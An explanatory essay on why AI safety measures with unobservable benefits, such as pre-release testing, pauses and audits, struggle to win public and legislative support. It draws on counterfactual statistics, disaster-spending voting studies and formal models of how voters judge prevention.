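# Public and legislative support for AI safety measures whose benefits cannot be observed

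## What an unobservable benefit is, and which AI safety measures have one

An AI safety measure is a rule, test, limit or expense meant to lower the chance of serious harm from AI systems. For example, a developer may test a model before releasing it, a legislature may require such tests, and a government may pay inspectors to check the results. With some of these measures, people can see the spending and delayed releases but not the benefit, which is a harm that did not occur. This is a statistical difficulty and, in a democracy, also a political one, because voters and legislators have to keep paying for a benefit they never see.

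There are three competing accounts of how voters respond to prevention. In the first, voters ignore prevention and reward help after a disaster. In the second, they would back prevention if they could tell useful measures from wasteful ones, but they usually can't. In the third, they already want prevention and officials misjudge them. None of these accounts depends on how large the danger from AI is. People see the same uneventful record whether they think the danger is large or small, and a benefit that nobody can observe may not exist.

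### A comparison with a world nobody sees

An unobservable benefit consists of harm not happening, so people can infer it but cannot see it. To claim that a precaution worked is to compare what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the precaution. Statisticians assign two "potential outcomes" to each person or thing under study, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it, and define the effect of the treatment as Y(1) − Y(0). A patient either takes a drug or does not, so at most one of the two values can be observed. Paul Holland called this the "fundamental problem of causal inference", and *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) adds that nobody can estimate the effect in a single case without further assumptions or information.

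Medical researchers get around this problem by giving a drug to some patients, withholding it from others and comparing the groups. A catastrophe that strikes a whole country, or everyone, leaves only one case to study. Counting each AI developer as a separate case is of limited help, because a careful company gains little if a careless rival causes the accident. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* points out that when N cases can affect one another, each has 2^N potential outcomes. If five developers each either adopt a measure or do not, each developer has 32 potential outcomes, and we can observe only one of them.

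Occasionally a comparison arises by accident. Juliette Kayyem, a former US Department of Homeland Security official, gave an example in the NPR interview *'The Devil Never Sleeps' makes the case for disaster preparedness* (2022). The Japanese earthquake of 2011 struck two nuclear plants on the same coast. Onagawa was closer to the epicentre and was hit harder, but its staff had prepared for such a failure and shut the plant down, while Fukushima melted down. The plants surely differed in other ways, but outsiders can still put some value on Onagawa's preparations because Fukushima failed.

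### What four quiet years can show

Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe is 2% a year, that a measure cuts it to 1% if it works, and that each year's risk is independent of the last. The probability of four years without a catastrophe is 0.99⁴, or 96.1%, if the measure works and 0.98⁴, or 92.2%, if it does nothing. The ratio of these probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is 1.04, and it measures how strongly four years without a catastrophe favour "it worked" over "it did nothing". An observer who began at even odds should end at 51% for "it worked".

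Waiting longer helps very slowly. Each further quiet year multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.98, about 1.01, so reaching a ratio of 3 takes ln 3 / ln(0.99/0.98), or about 108 quiet years, and would raise the observer's confidence only from 50% to 75%. A catastrophe would probably happen before then, because even if the measure works exactly as its designers hoped, the probability of 108 years without one is about 34%.

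The measure in this example lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe over four years from 7.8% to 3.9%, which would justify a large expense if the catastrophe were bad enough. But observers cannot tell from the record that the measure works. A year with a catastrophe is twice as probable if the measure does nothing, so one such year cancels the evidence of about 68 quiet ones, even though a working measure still leaves a 1% chance of catastrophe every year.

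A sceptic will object that the comparison leaves out a further possibility, that there was never any danger. Adding it gives these probabilities of a quiet record:

| Hypothesis | Four quiet years | 108 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is 2% a year and the measure does nothing | 92.2% | 11% |
| The danger is 2% a year and the measure halves it | 96.1% | 34% |
| There is no danger | 100% | 100% |

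After four calm years, the evidence favours "there was no danger" over "the measure worked", again by a ratio of 1.04. A sceptic is therefore right to become a little more sceptical with each calm year, but not much more.

Surgeons face a version of this problem when they report a series of operations with no complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that after n cases with no adverse event, for n above 30, the true risk may still be as high as 3/n at 95% confidence. By this rule, it takes about 150 years without an event to rule out a yearly risk above 2%, and 300 to rule out one above 1%. Four years are too few for the rule, but the exact calculation shows that four years without an event cannot rule out a yearly risk as high as 53%.

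### Two paradoxes with similar names

The preparedness paradox is the tendency to judge a danger as exaggerated because precautions against it worked. Kayyem told NPR that people prepare, the damage is small as a result, and then everyone wonders why they went to the trouble. Her example was the year-2000 computer problem. *The Prophet's Paradox*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that the more people believe a prophet beforehand, the less credit the prophet gets afterwards. A captain is blamed for hitting an iceberg but gets no medal for steering round it. The post, which also cites the ozone layer, claims that success in one emergency can weaken public support for precautions against the next. It supports this claim with examples and cites no surveys.

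Two posts on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, apply this idea to AI. *The world keeps getting saved and you don't notice* criticizes people who think the alignment problem (how to make AI systems act as people intend) is exaggerated because chatbots already behave decently. It argues that developers worked to make them behave that way. *Trust is gone AI safety needs individuals* uses the term "preparedness paradox" and attributes the problem to poor publicity, because the public hears much more about the feared disaster than about the work that averted it.

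The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose gave the name "prevention paradox" to a different observation, that a measure which helps a population a great deal may offer little to each person who takes part. *Sick individuals and sick populations* (Rose, 1985) illustrates this with Down's syndrome. Mothers under 30 had a low individual risk, about 0.7 per 1,000 births, but they had 78% of all births and so 51% of the affected babies. Mothers of 40 and over had a many times higher individual risk but only 13% of the affected babies. A programme for only high-risk women would miss most cases, and a programme for everyone would ask many people to take part for a tiny personal gain.

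Rose's paradox can hold even when no one is mistaken. A driver is right to think that wearing a seat belt today will almost certainly make no difference, yet researchers can count the lives that belts save across a country. The preparedness paradox requires people to misjudge the danger itself, and it can arise even when every resident of a town has gained enormously from its flood wall. Both paradoxes can weaken public support. Rose remarked that preventive medicine has few grateful patients, and *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* infers from his work that the public may only weakly support measures that ask many people to change their behaviour to prevent comparatively few cases.

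### The opposite error

If no disaster follows a precaution, the precaution may have worked or it may have been useless. A reader of *The world keeps getting saved and you don't notice* made this point about the year-2000 repairs. If a few systems had failed badly, the reader wrote, one could estimate what the repairs had achieved everywhere else, but if nobody had a disaster, perhaps the danger was overblown and the work wasteful. The post's author agreed that this was a fair question, and a harder one than the post had tried to answer.

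A precaution can also do harm without anyone noticing. Rose recalled a World Health Organization trial of clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug that seems to have killed more people than it saved, although fatal complications occurred in only about one per 1,000 patients a year. The trial allowed investigators to detect this, but a doctor prescribing the drug in ordinary practice would have seen mostly healthy patients and might well have credited the drug. An AI safety measure could also backfire unnoticed. For instance, a pause by cautious developers could let a reckless one take the lead, and nobody could tell from several calm years whether this had happened.

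The absence of a disaster therefore doesn't show whether a measure's supporters or its critics are right, and better evidence has to come from elsewhere. Another reader of the LessWrong post imagined an engineer who sets a computer's clock forward and watches the program fail, so that a manager can see what would happen without the fix before approving the bill. Developers can do something similar with AI by running the same model many times in a sealed test, with a safeguard switched on and then off, and counting the failures. Near misses also provide evidence. Applying a test result to the world still requires an inference, and a result for one safeguard is weak evidence about another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that preventing a dangerous action, interrupting a spreading failure and keeping the capacity to recover each require their own evidence of effectiveness.

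### AI safety measures, by what the public can see

Many of the safety measures AI companies have promised have benefits that cannot be observed. Developers of frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at the time, publish safety policies describing which tests they run and how they will respond to the results. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds that these policies concentrate on prevention, through evaluations of what a model can do, conditions for release and limits on use, and neglect who does what when prevention fails.

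Pre-release testing checks a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before the developer releases it. Containment restricts what a model can reach, for example by keeping it off the internet during a test. Security of model weights protects the numbers that make up a trained model, since a thief who copies them has the model. A pause stops training or release for a time. The results of all four are mostly harmful events that don't happen. Testing is a partial exception, because a developer may publish an alarming result. During a pause, the public mainly notices that it cannot have a product.

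Audits and incident reporting produce documents. Readers can learn from an audit that an outsider looked, and perhaps what they found, but not what would have gone wrong without the audit. An incident report records a harm or a near miss, which makes the danger easier to see but not the benefit of reporting. A rise in the number of reports is also ambiguous, since it may come from more accidents or from companies reporting more honestly.

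Child-safety rules and data-centre limits both have effects that people notice, but only the child-safety rules have a safety benefit that can in principle be measured. Parents can see that a chatbot now asks for a user's age or refuses certain conversations with minors. Because the harms befall individual children, researchers can estimate the benefit by comparing rates of harm before and after a rule, or between places with and without it. With a limit on data centres, the buildings that house the computers for AI, residents notice local effects such as a construction site that stays empty or less strain on the power supply. Any safety benefit would come from slower growth in the computing power available to developers, and that benefit is as unobservable as the benefit of a pause. A limit that a town adopts purely to hold down electricity bills is not an AI safety measure in the sense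 used here.

The bill for each measure goes first to the companies, and parts of it travel further:

| Measure | What the public sees | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | Little, apart from published findings | The developer, in staff, computing time and delay; customers who wait |
| Containment | Nothing unless it fails | The developer, whose work slows down; users, if the product can do less |
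| Security of model weights | Nothing unless a theft comes to light | The developer; outside researchers who lose access; taxpayers, if the state helps |
| Pauses | A late or missing product | The developer and its investors; would-be users |
| Audits | A report or certificate | The developer, in fees and staff time; taxpayers, if a public body does the work |
| Incident reports | An account of a harm or near miss | The developer, in legal exposure and reputation; the agency that reads the reports |
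| Child-safety rules | Changed products and age checks | Companies; adults who must prove their age; minors who lose access |
| Data-centre limits | Fewer or different buildings | Developers and builders; towns that forgo jobs and tax revenue; users, if prices rise |

Mengesha describes a resulting imbalance in which the benefits spread over many people, while the costs fall on whoever must slow development, narrow a release or keep capacity in reserve. His argument concerns the capacity to respond to failures, but it fits most of the measures above. The imbalance also means that ordinary voters seldom pay for AI safety directly. If it affects them at all, it is through higher prices or delayed products.

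Some of the downsides of safety measures are also unobservable. In a comment on the same LessWrong post, a self-described devil's advocate argued that heavy regulation of nuclear power, aviation and medical technology holds people back in ways they cannot even imagine. Similarly, if a safety measure keeps researchers from using a model that would have helped them find a medicine, nobody will know which medicine was lost. The common contrast between visible costs and invisible benefits is accurate for money spent, but it leaves out these losses.

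### How support for such measures forms

A person may favour a measure but give the issue little weight when they think about politics or vote. That weight is called salience, and polls can easily conflate it with which side a person takes. Framing is the choice of which aspect of an issue a message puts first. For example, a message can present the same testing rule as protection against terrorists or as a burden on business. To find out which features of a proposal affect support, researchers use a conjoint experiment, a survey in which respondents choose between proposals whose features vary at random. The pattern of choices shows how much each feature matters. In federal countries, which legislature decides also matters, because a national law can override state laws on the same matter. This is called preemption, and it can remove a measure that a state's voters support.

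A visible event can change this quickly. Political scientists call a sudden event that draws attention to a danger a focusing event, and Mengesha reports that many researchers expect harmful incidents or near misses to be necessary before strict and costly AI rules become politically feasible. Until then, voters must rely on ordinary results. Judging officeholders by results already seen is called retrospective voting, and it treats disaster relief and prevention very differently. Relief spending goes to the people a disaster has hit, so it is visible and its recipients are grateful. Prevention spending comes before the disaster, to make it less likely or less damaging, and when it succeeds, voters may have no result to judge.

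## The view that voters reward relief and ignore prevention

Many political scientists regard retrospective voting as a workable way to hold officials accountable, because voters who judge by results don't need to know much about policy. But it works only for results that voters notice, so an official seeking re-election has good reason to send cheques after a flood but little reason to dig drains beforehand.

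Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, supplied the main evidence that American voters behave this way.

### Disaster spending and presidential votes

Presidents don't cause natural disasters, so voters can fairly judge only what the government did before and after them. Healy and Malhotra combined presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending records and estimates of disaster damage for some 3,100 US counties. They used official programme descriptions to classify the spending as relief, such as payments for lost crops and grants to families, or preparedness (their term for prevention), such as flood control and training for firefighters.

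Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government consistently spent far more on disaster relief than on preparedness. Disasters did an average of $16.5 billion of damage a year in 2008 dollars, while the government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Relief spending rose from $5.00 per person in the three years before the 1988 election to $68.18 in the three years before the 2004 election. Over the same period, preparedness spending fell from $1.41 to $0.53 per person, but it rose to $3.55 if one counts a programme of grants to fire departments that mostly concerned terrorism.

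Simply comparing counties that received a lot of relief with counties that received little would mislead, because a hurricane coast differs from a mountain valley in many ways besides its weather. Healy and Malhotra instead compared each county with itself at other elections. Their basic equation was:

vote share = county effect + year effect + β₁ × damage + β₂ × relief + β₃ × preparedness + β₄ × previous vote share

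Vote share is the percentage of the county's vote that went to the president's party. The county effect accounts for anything about a county that stays constant, and the year effect accounts for anything that affected the whole country, such as a recession. The estimates of β₂ and β₃ therefore come from changes in a county's spending that differ from the changes elsewhere. Spending is measured as ln(dollars per person + 1), summed over three years, which keeps a few very large sums from dominating.

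In the fuller version of this equation, the coefficient for relief was 0.454 (standard error 0.133). If relief in a county rises from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gains about 0.77 percentage points. Nationally, this is one extra vote for about every $27,000 of relief. The coefficient for preparedness was −0.136 (standard error 0.104), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. These results barely changed when Healy and Malhotra controlled for income, race and other federal spending.

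The 95% confidence interval for preparedness reaches no higher than about 0.07, less than a sixth of the estimate for relief. The data are therefore precise enough to show that voters gave little reward, if any, for a proportional increase in preparedness. The comparison per dollar is weaker because preparedness budgets were so small. At the top of the interval, preparedness would cost about $11,500 per vote, compared with $27,000 for relief by the same method. The data therefore do not rule out that a dollar of preparedness won as many votes as a dollar of relief, although the best estimate is that it won none.

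Officials seem to have spent accordingly. A county received about 1.8% more relief for each additional percentage point of the vote it had given the president's party at the previous election. Preparedness spending followed no such pattern.

*Natural disasters and voter gratitude* examined French municipalities where the mayor sought re-election between 2008 and 2020. A natural disaster lowered the mayor's chances, and voters rewarded investment spending and lower debt. Prevention plans softened the effect of disasters on municipal budgets, but voters did not reward mayors for the plans.

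### How a dollar of preparedness came to save fifteen

Voters' indifference to preparedness matters mainly if preparedness works. Healy and Malhotra therefore estimated how damage in a county varied with preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles, again with county and year effects. Places often receive this money just after a bad disaster, when damage would have fallen anyway, so they also controlled for earlier damage and relief, which lowered the estimated effect somewhat. In their preferred estimate, 1% more preparedness spending reduced later damage by 0.105%.

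They then converted the percentages into money:

- Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so 1% of it was $6.7 million.
- Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, and 0.105% of that was about $49.4 million.
- Dividing the second sum by the first gives $7.37 of damage avoided in one election cycle per dollar spent.

A levee lasts longer than one cycle, so savings in later cycles also count, but they are worth less. Healy and Malhotra assumed 4% annual interest and 6% annual wear, which together divide the benefit's value by about 1.47 every four years. The total over all future cycles is then roughly $7.37 / 0.48, or about $15.

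The standard error of the damage estimate was 0.042, which gives this figure a 95% range of about $3 to $27, even if the assumed interest and wear are right. The figure is also an average, and the next dollar would save less than past ones did because governments presumably build the most urgent projects first. Even so, Healy and Malhotra calculated that spending another $1 per person on preparedness, about $291 million in total, would have brought a net gain of about $4 billion.

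The researchers could estimate this benefit only because they had thousands of counties to compare. The benefit of prevention is therefore easier to estimate for floods than for a single AI catastrophe, yet voters still did not measurably reward prevention.

### Why relief might win votes when preparedness does not

Healy and Malhotra considered five explanations for why voters don't reward preparedness spending, but could test only some of them. One is that a project's benefits come after the government that paid for it has left office. They looked separately at projects that began and ended within one presidential term, which made up about 45% of preparedness spending, and found that voters didn't reward these either. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because a levee may be finished within a term and the flood it protects against may still not come for ten years.

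Relief in the last year before an election had about the same effect as relief over three years, which counts against another possibility, that voters care only about recent events. Healy and Malhotra use "myopic" to mean that voters are unwilling to pay before a disaster.

Another possibility is that people overlook preparedness. If they miss only small projects, large ones should win some votes, but Healy and Malhotra found no size above which voters responded. However, size is a poor measure of publicity, and they had no data on news coverage. Some evidence hints that prevention fares better when people can see it. Airport security, which every passenger sees, received large sums after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each through Project Impact, which involved local businesses and community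 leaders. Between 1996 and 2000 the vote share of the Democrats, who then held the presidency, changed by 1.9 points more in their favour in these counties than elsewhere. The communities may have differed in other ways, and Healy and Malhotra treat the result as only suggestive.

The best-supported explanation concerns who receives the money. Most relief reaches people as payments, while almost all preparedness spending goes to public goods such as flood walls. When Healy and Malhotra separated the two kinds of relief, direct payments to individuals had a coefficient of 0.519, while collective relief, such as clearing debris, had one of −0.051, which was not statistically different from zero. Voters thus rewarded public works no more after a disaster than before one. They may reward direct payments whenever they come, but the data can't settle this because only 0.4% of preparedness spending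 went to individuals.

The remaining explanation is that people behind a flood wall cannot see what would have happened without it, whereas people who receive a cheque can easily work out how much poorer they would be without the money. Of the explanations, this one applies most directly to AI safety measures, but Healy and Malhotra report no direct test of it. Their equation allowed earlier preparedness to have a larger effect on votes in counties with heavier damage, where a disaster had put it to use, and they found no effect there.

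### How long gratitude lasts

Relief also wins votes outside the United States, at least for a while. In August 2002, the river Elbe flooded parts of Germany about a month before a federal election that most observers expected Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's Social Democrats to lose. His government sent about 45,000 soldiers, began emergency payments within days and set up a €7.1 billion relief fund. *How Lasting is Voter Gratitude* (Bechtel and Hainmueller 2011) uses this episode to measure how quickly electoral rewards fade.

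Compared with 1998, the Social Democrats' vote share was about 4 points higher in the 29 electoral districts that the flood hit and about 3 points lower in the other 270, so the flood and the response to it gained the party about 7 points. This estimate assumes that the party's vote share would otherwise have moved in parallel in the two groups, as it had almost exactly between 1994 and 1998.

Bechtel and Hainmueller found little sign that Schröder's opposition to a war in Iraq won his party the votes in the flooded districts. This was a possible explanation because nearly all of those districts lay in eastern Germany. In August, about 15% of eastern respondents named the flood among the three most important problems, while about 1% named Iraq. The party's gains also shrank with distance from the river, even within eastern states.

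By 2005 the advantage in the flooded districts had fallen to about 2 points, roughly a quarter of the original gain. In 2009 it was 1.3 points in the simplest comparison and 0.7 to 0.9 after controlling for other changes in the districts, and these smaller estimates were no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Bechtel and Hainmueller think this is close to the longest that voters' gratitude can last, since the help was huge, went straight to the victims and arrived just before the vote. They note that dealing with climate change or financial instability takes politicians decades of much less visible effort. Some of the decline may have had causes other than forgetting, such as the departure of the politicians responsible for the help.

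Concern about a danger also fades. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30% of residents put repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters called hurricane protection their top concern. The two surveys, both cited by Healy and Malhotra, counted answers differently, so the true fall was probably smaller, but it is very unlikely to have been slight.

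### Voters who can see the odds

If voters looked only at results, they would reward lucky officials and punish unlucky ones. Psychologists call this outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when chance produced it. It would discourage prevention, because a reckless government that avoided disaster by luck would look as good as a careful one.

*Risk Preferences in the Delegation Process* (Schwaninger, Mühlböck and Sauermann, 2024) describes an online test for outcome bias with 1,059 participants in Britain. Each group had an incumbent, a challenger and one voter. The incumbent divided ten points between a safe option and a lottery on the voter's behalf, and the challenger proposed a division for the next term. Every voter knew the odds and saw both choices before deciding whom to elect, and some also saw whether the incumbent's lottery had won. The points were worth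 money to the voter, and the politicians earned money by winning the election.

Voters mostly judged incumbents on their choices rather than the results. They re-elected the incumbent in 84.8% of cases when the incumbent's choice was closer to the level of risk they wanted, and in 24.1% when the challenger's was closer. A good result made no significant difference. A bad result hurt the incumbent only when it had been the less likely outcome, and this pattern was not consistent across the statistical tests. Schwaninger and colleagues find only qualified evidence of outcome bias, although they cite earlier experiments in which it was stronger.

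People in the experiment could evidently judge a precaution by its merits when they saw the decision and the odds, so the view that voters ignore prevention does not always hold. Real voters seldom see either one. They might find an engineer's estimate of the risk of a flood, but there are no agreed odds for a catastrophe from AI, so they may have only the outcome to judge by.

### What the view predicts for AI

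Suppose a legislature requires developers to test frontier models before release, and four years pass without a serious accident. On this view, the legislators who voted for the rule can expect to gain no votes at the next election, even if it prevented a catastrophe. They can also expect to lose none, because Healy and Malhotra found no sign that voters punish preparedness. But the companies that pay for testing have a strong reason to lobby against the rule, and a legislator who expects no votes for resisting them may well give way.

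If voters punish officials for disasters, an official still has an incentive to prevent them, even without getting credit for it. The evidence on such punishment is mixed. Damage itself had no significant effect on votes in Healy and Malhotra's data, but voters did punish the French mayors, and *Disasters and Elections* found that one historical disaster hurt the incumbent overall, even after relief. For rare catastrophes the incentive is weak regardless, because one will most likely not occur during an official's term, whether the official supports or opposes a useful measure.

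The view predicts a rush to act after a serious accident, and flood control in California offers a precedent. In January 2005, experts described the flood danger in the state's Central Valley as a "ticking time bomb", but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina. Supporters of a 2006 bond measure that provided $4.1 billion for flood control cited the hurricane in their ballot argument, and 64% of voters approved the measure. It won 67% in Los Angeles County, which would gain little directly from most of the work.

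Any rush to adopt safety measures after a disaster would have to achieve its aims quickly. Hurricane Betsy, which struck New Orleans in 1965, led to a federal project to improve the city's levees. Officials planned to finish the project in 1978 but postponed completion to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was still incomplete when Katrina arrived. An AI inspectorate founded after an accident could likewise lose its staff and budget after several calm years. And if voters reward cheques more than public works, officials would have more to gain from compensating the victims of the accident than from preventing another.

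### What votes can't reveal

The main weakness of this view is that it relies on inferring what people want from how they vote. Healy and Malhotra write that voters are unwilling to spend on disasters before they happen, but their data show only that votes did not change with such spending. A voter who knew about a flood project and thought it a waste looks the same in the election returns as one who had never heard of it. Federal preparedness spending came to a dollar or two per person over three years, so voters who had never heard of such projects were probably common. Others may have approved of the project but cared more about taxes or abortion.

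Voters can also fail to respond to programmes that are much easier to notice. *Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* (2026) studied counties that received private investment because of the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law the United States has passed. The law promised near-term benefits and few direct costs, yet the investment brought no consistent reward or punishment in the 2024 elections. This result does not show that people dislike new factories.

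Past experience may also matter. *Voter Responses to Climate Adaptation in High-Risk Communities* found that a policy to address climate risks brought incumbents no overall gain, but a modest one in places where earlier disruption to insurance had been limited. Where the disruption was chronic, residents already had a settled, poor opinion of the governor, and the policy brought no gain. The paper's explanation is that voters judge whether a policy is adequate to the problem, which is different from not caring about prevention.

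The same election returns could occur if voters want prevention but don't reward it because they can't tell a useful project from a wasteful one. Studies that asked people directly, including *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, found strong support for prevention. A legislator cannot tell from the county data whether the public rejects such spending or has never heard of it.

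## The view that voters cannot tell useful prevention from waste

A voter who sees a new flood wall can't easily tell whether it protects the town or mainly enriches the mayor's friends in construction. Voters who suspect corruption may give officials no credit for prevention, even though they understand the danger and want protection. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a mathematical model of elections in which voters face a similar problem.

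### Why voters might re-elect officials who spend too little

Prevention in the model has costs now and may bring benefits over time. Only politicians know their own motives, but voters are fully rational and draw the best inference they can from what they see. Gailmard and Patty show that such voters may be certain that incumbents spend less on prevention than is good for voters, yet re-elect them at very high rates. The voters would even punish an incumbent who spent more. This is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour.

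An example with invented numbers, much cruder than Gailmard and Patty's model, shows how this can happen. A voter thinks it 60% likely that the incumbent is public-spirited and 40% likely that the incumbent is self-serving. A public-spirited politician spends on prevention 30% of the time, whenever a worthwhile project comes up. A self-serving one spends 80% of the time, because contractors return the favour whether or not the project is any good. The voter sees the spending but can't judge the project, and updates by Bayes' rule:

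- The probability that the incumbent spends is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.50.
- If the incumbent spends, the probability that the incumbent is public-spirited falls to 0.18 / 0.50 = 36%.
- If the incumbent does not spend, it rises to 0.42 / 0.50 = 84%.

If the challenger also looks 60% likely to be public-spirited, the voter should replace an incumbent who spends and keep one who doesn't, even though the voter doesn't oppose prevention and isn't short-sighted.

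Politicians can foresee this. Suppose the game runs in this order:

1. The incumbent learns whether a worthwhile project is available.
2. The incumbent decides whether to spend.
3. The voter sees the decision and chooses between the incumbent and the challenger.
4. The winner serves a last term and, with no further election to face, follows their own motives.

If both kinds of politician value the last term more than anything they would gain from a project now, neither spends before the election. The voter learns nothing about the incumbent and still thinks the incumbent is 60% likely to be public-spirited, which is enough for re-election if the challenger looks no better. The voter knows that a worthwhile project goes unbuilt 30% of the time, but voting the incumbent out would not change that. If an incumbent did spend, the voter would suspect that the incumbent was self-serving, because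 self-serving politicians gain the most from spending, and would vote for the challenger.

The example assumes that self-serving politicians spend more often. If we swap the two rates, so that public-spirited politicians spend 80% of the time and self-serving ones 30%, spending raises the voter's estimate that the politician is public-spirited from 60% to 80%, and not spending lowers it to 30%. Whether a rational voter punishes prevention therefore depends on which type of politician the voter thinks is more likely to spend on it.

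According to *Learning about Voter Rationality* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2018), Gailmard and Patty showed in an earlier version of their argument that rational voters may reward politicians who provide relief but no prevention. Healy and Malhotra found roughly this pattern, but no clear sign of the punishment that Gailmard and Patty's model predicts. The lack of punishment is only weak evidence against the model, because politicians who expect punishment will avoid the spending that would provoke it, leaving few cases in the election returns. This also makes the model hard to test.

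### When a good policy looks like a bad one

Voters may also doubt that a politician can design a measure that works. Gibbs and Shaver (2026) model this problem in *Dynamic Policy Development and Implementation*. A politician has two periods before an election and can carry out a policy only once. In each period, a competent politician who does not yet have a well-designed version develops one with some fixed probability. An incompetent politician never does. Voters see whether and when the politician acts, but they see the policy's quality only if it visibly succeeds before the election. Only well-designed policies can succeed, and some do not succeed in time.

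In the equilibrium that is best for voters, a competent politician acts as soon as a well-designed policy is ready, and otherwise does nothing. An incompetent one acts early, late or not at all, in proportions that imitate a competent politician who has had bad luck, so voters who see no success can't tell the two apart.

How much this matters depends on how visible success is. Suppose that half of politicians are competent, that a competent one has a 50% chance of developing a good policy in each period, and that politicians care only about re-election. Competent politicians then act 75% of the time, and Gibbs and Shaver's formulas give these results:

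| Chance per period that a good policy visibly succeeds | How often incompetent politicians act | Share of enacted policies that are well designed | Voters' belief that the politician is competent, if they see no success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11% | 88% | 22% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 33% |
| 10% | 72% | 51% | 47% |

Prevention belongs near the bottom of the table, because its success is usually invisible. In those rows, incompetent politicians act almost as often as competent ones, and only about half of the policies are good. Voters who see no success barely change their opinion of the politician, from 50% to 47%. They would therefore give politicians little reward or punishment, much like in the election returns for preparedness spending.

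Politicians may also gain from a policy regardless of whether it works, for instance by pleasing an allied interest group. Gibbs and Shaver assume that voters know the size of this gain. Suppose that, in the middle row of the table, the gain is worth as much to the politician as a 20-point rise in the chance of re-election. Incompetent politicians then act 71% of the time instead of 50%. Voters who see a policy without success put the chance that the politician is competent at 26%, compared with 46% for a politician who did nothing, so an official who stands to gain from a measure looks better by not acting.

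A policy's timing gives voters a clue to its quality, but a weak one for prevention. Incompetent politicians tend to act late, because an early policy has more time to succeed and its failure is therefore stronger evidence against them. With no private gain and a 50% chance of visible success per period, 67% of early policies and 50% of late ones are well designed. When the chance is 10%, the figures are 52% and 49%.

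Gibbs and Shaver count emergency preparedness among the policies whose results take a long time to appear, and they argue that scepticism towards such policies is a rational response to what voters can see. Their model omits the possibility that a bad policy fails visibly, which matters for prevention because everyone can see a bad flood wall fail when the river rises.

Ashworth and colleagues consider what rational voters learn from a disaster. In their simplest example, voters know nothing about a town's preparations until a hurricane reveals exactly how good they were. Voters who start with a favourable view of the incumbent re-elect every incumbent where no hurricane strikes, but only those who prepared well where one does. A disaster can therefore change votes even if nobody blames the incumbent for the weather.

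If voters would reward useful prevention whenever they could recognize it, preparedness spending should win votes in places where a disaster has tested it. Healy and Malhotra found no such effect in heavily damaged counties. This is evidence against the view but does not refute it, because even after a disaster, residents may not have recognized what the spending achieved.

### Mistakes about cost, and leaders who profit from them

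Unlike the voters in these models, real people make mistakes. In *Preferences for Prevention*, Andrews and Ryan (2022) studied one they call cost conflation, the assumption that expensive problems have expensive solutions. But a cheap valve may prevent an explosion that would destroy a factory, and protecting a few houses from a small flood may cost more than the houses are worth.

*Preferences for Prevention* reports an experiment in which participants' decisions affected how much money they earned. Participants believed that preventing a disaster cost more when the disaster would do more damage, even when the researchers explicitly told them otherwise. As a result, they failed to prevent smaller disasters and paid too much to prevent large ones that had cheap solutions. The paper also reports evidence that overemphasizing the damage can undermine prevention, because people come to see the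 disaster as too big to solve.

These participants had the correct information and did not fully use it, so publishing accurate costs may not be enough. Cost conflation also gives dishonest officials an opportunity to inflate costs, because people who expect protection from a great danger to be expensive may not be surprised by a high price.

People do become warier when they know that a leader can profit from a high bill. *Climate Games* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2024) describes a "disaster game" that researchers use to study disaster prevention. Each member of a group receives real money, which a simulated disaster will probably wipe out unless the group contributes enough to avert it. If the group succeeds, members keep whatever money they have left.

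UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* describes a version of the experiment with leaders, run by the political scientist Talbot Andrews and colleagues. Thirty students took part in groups of five. Leaders knew what prevention would cost and could exaggerate the cost when they reported it to citizens. In some conditions, a leader earned money if citizens contributed too much. Citizens in those conditions trusted leaders less and contributed less to prevention.

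This experiment is the most direct evidence that distrust can reduce support for prevention when the danger stays the same, because it changed only the leaders' incentives. But the sample was small, and the citizens were deciding how much to pay, not whom to elect. Andrews suggests that committing funds to a specific plan in advance would increase trust. By her account, the mayor of a small Oklahoma town asked for disaster prevention money with few details and embezzled about $4 million. She also suspects that people prefer carbon taxes that raise no extra revenue, because such taxes leave a government nothing to misuse. The experiment did not test either remedy.

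### Who gains from an AI safety rule

Voters can have similar suspicions about AI safety measures. Suppose a legislature requires every developer of frontier models to spend $10 million a year on testing. This is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but half the revenue of a company that takes in $20 million. The rule may prevent accidents, but it also protects the large company from competition by the small one. If the large company endorses the rule, voters can't tell which effect the company wants.

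The managers of a government AI inspectorate might ask for more staff and a bigger budget whether or not the danger was growing. If voters expect the request in either case, it gives them no evidence of whether the danger is growing. They would have to learn about the danger from someone with less to gain.

A rule can be worth having even if it benefits a leading company or an agency. But a voter who suspects that the sponsor is backing the rule for that benefit may support it without giving the sponsor credit, or may oppose a rule they would have accepted from a sponsor they trusted. A poll about the rule alone would not detect the first reaction. Polls on trust in government and in AI companies give some idea of how common such suspicion is, but they don't show whether it changes votes.

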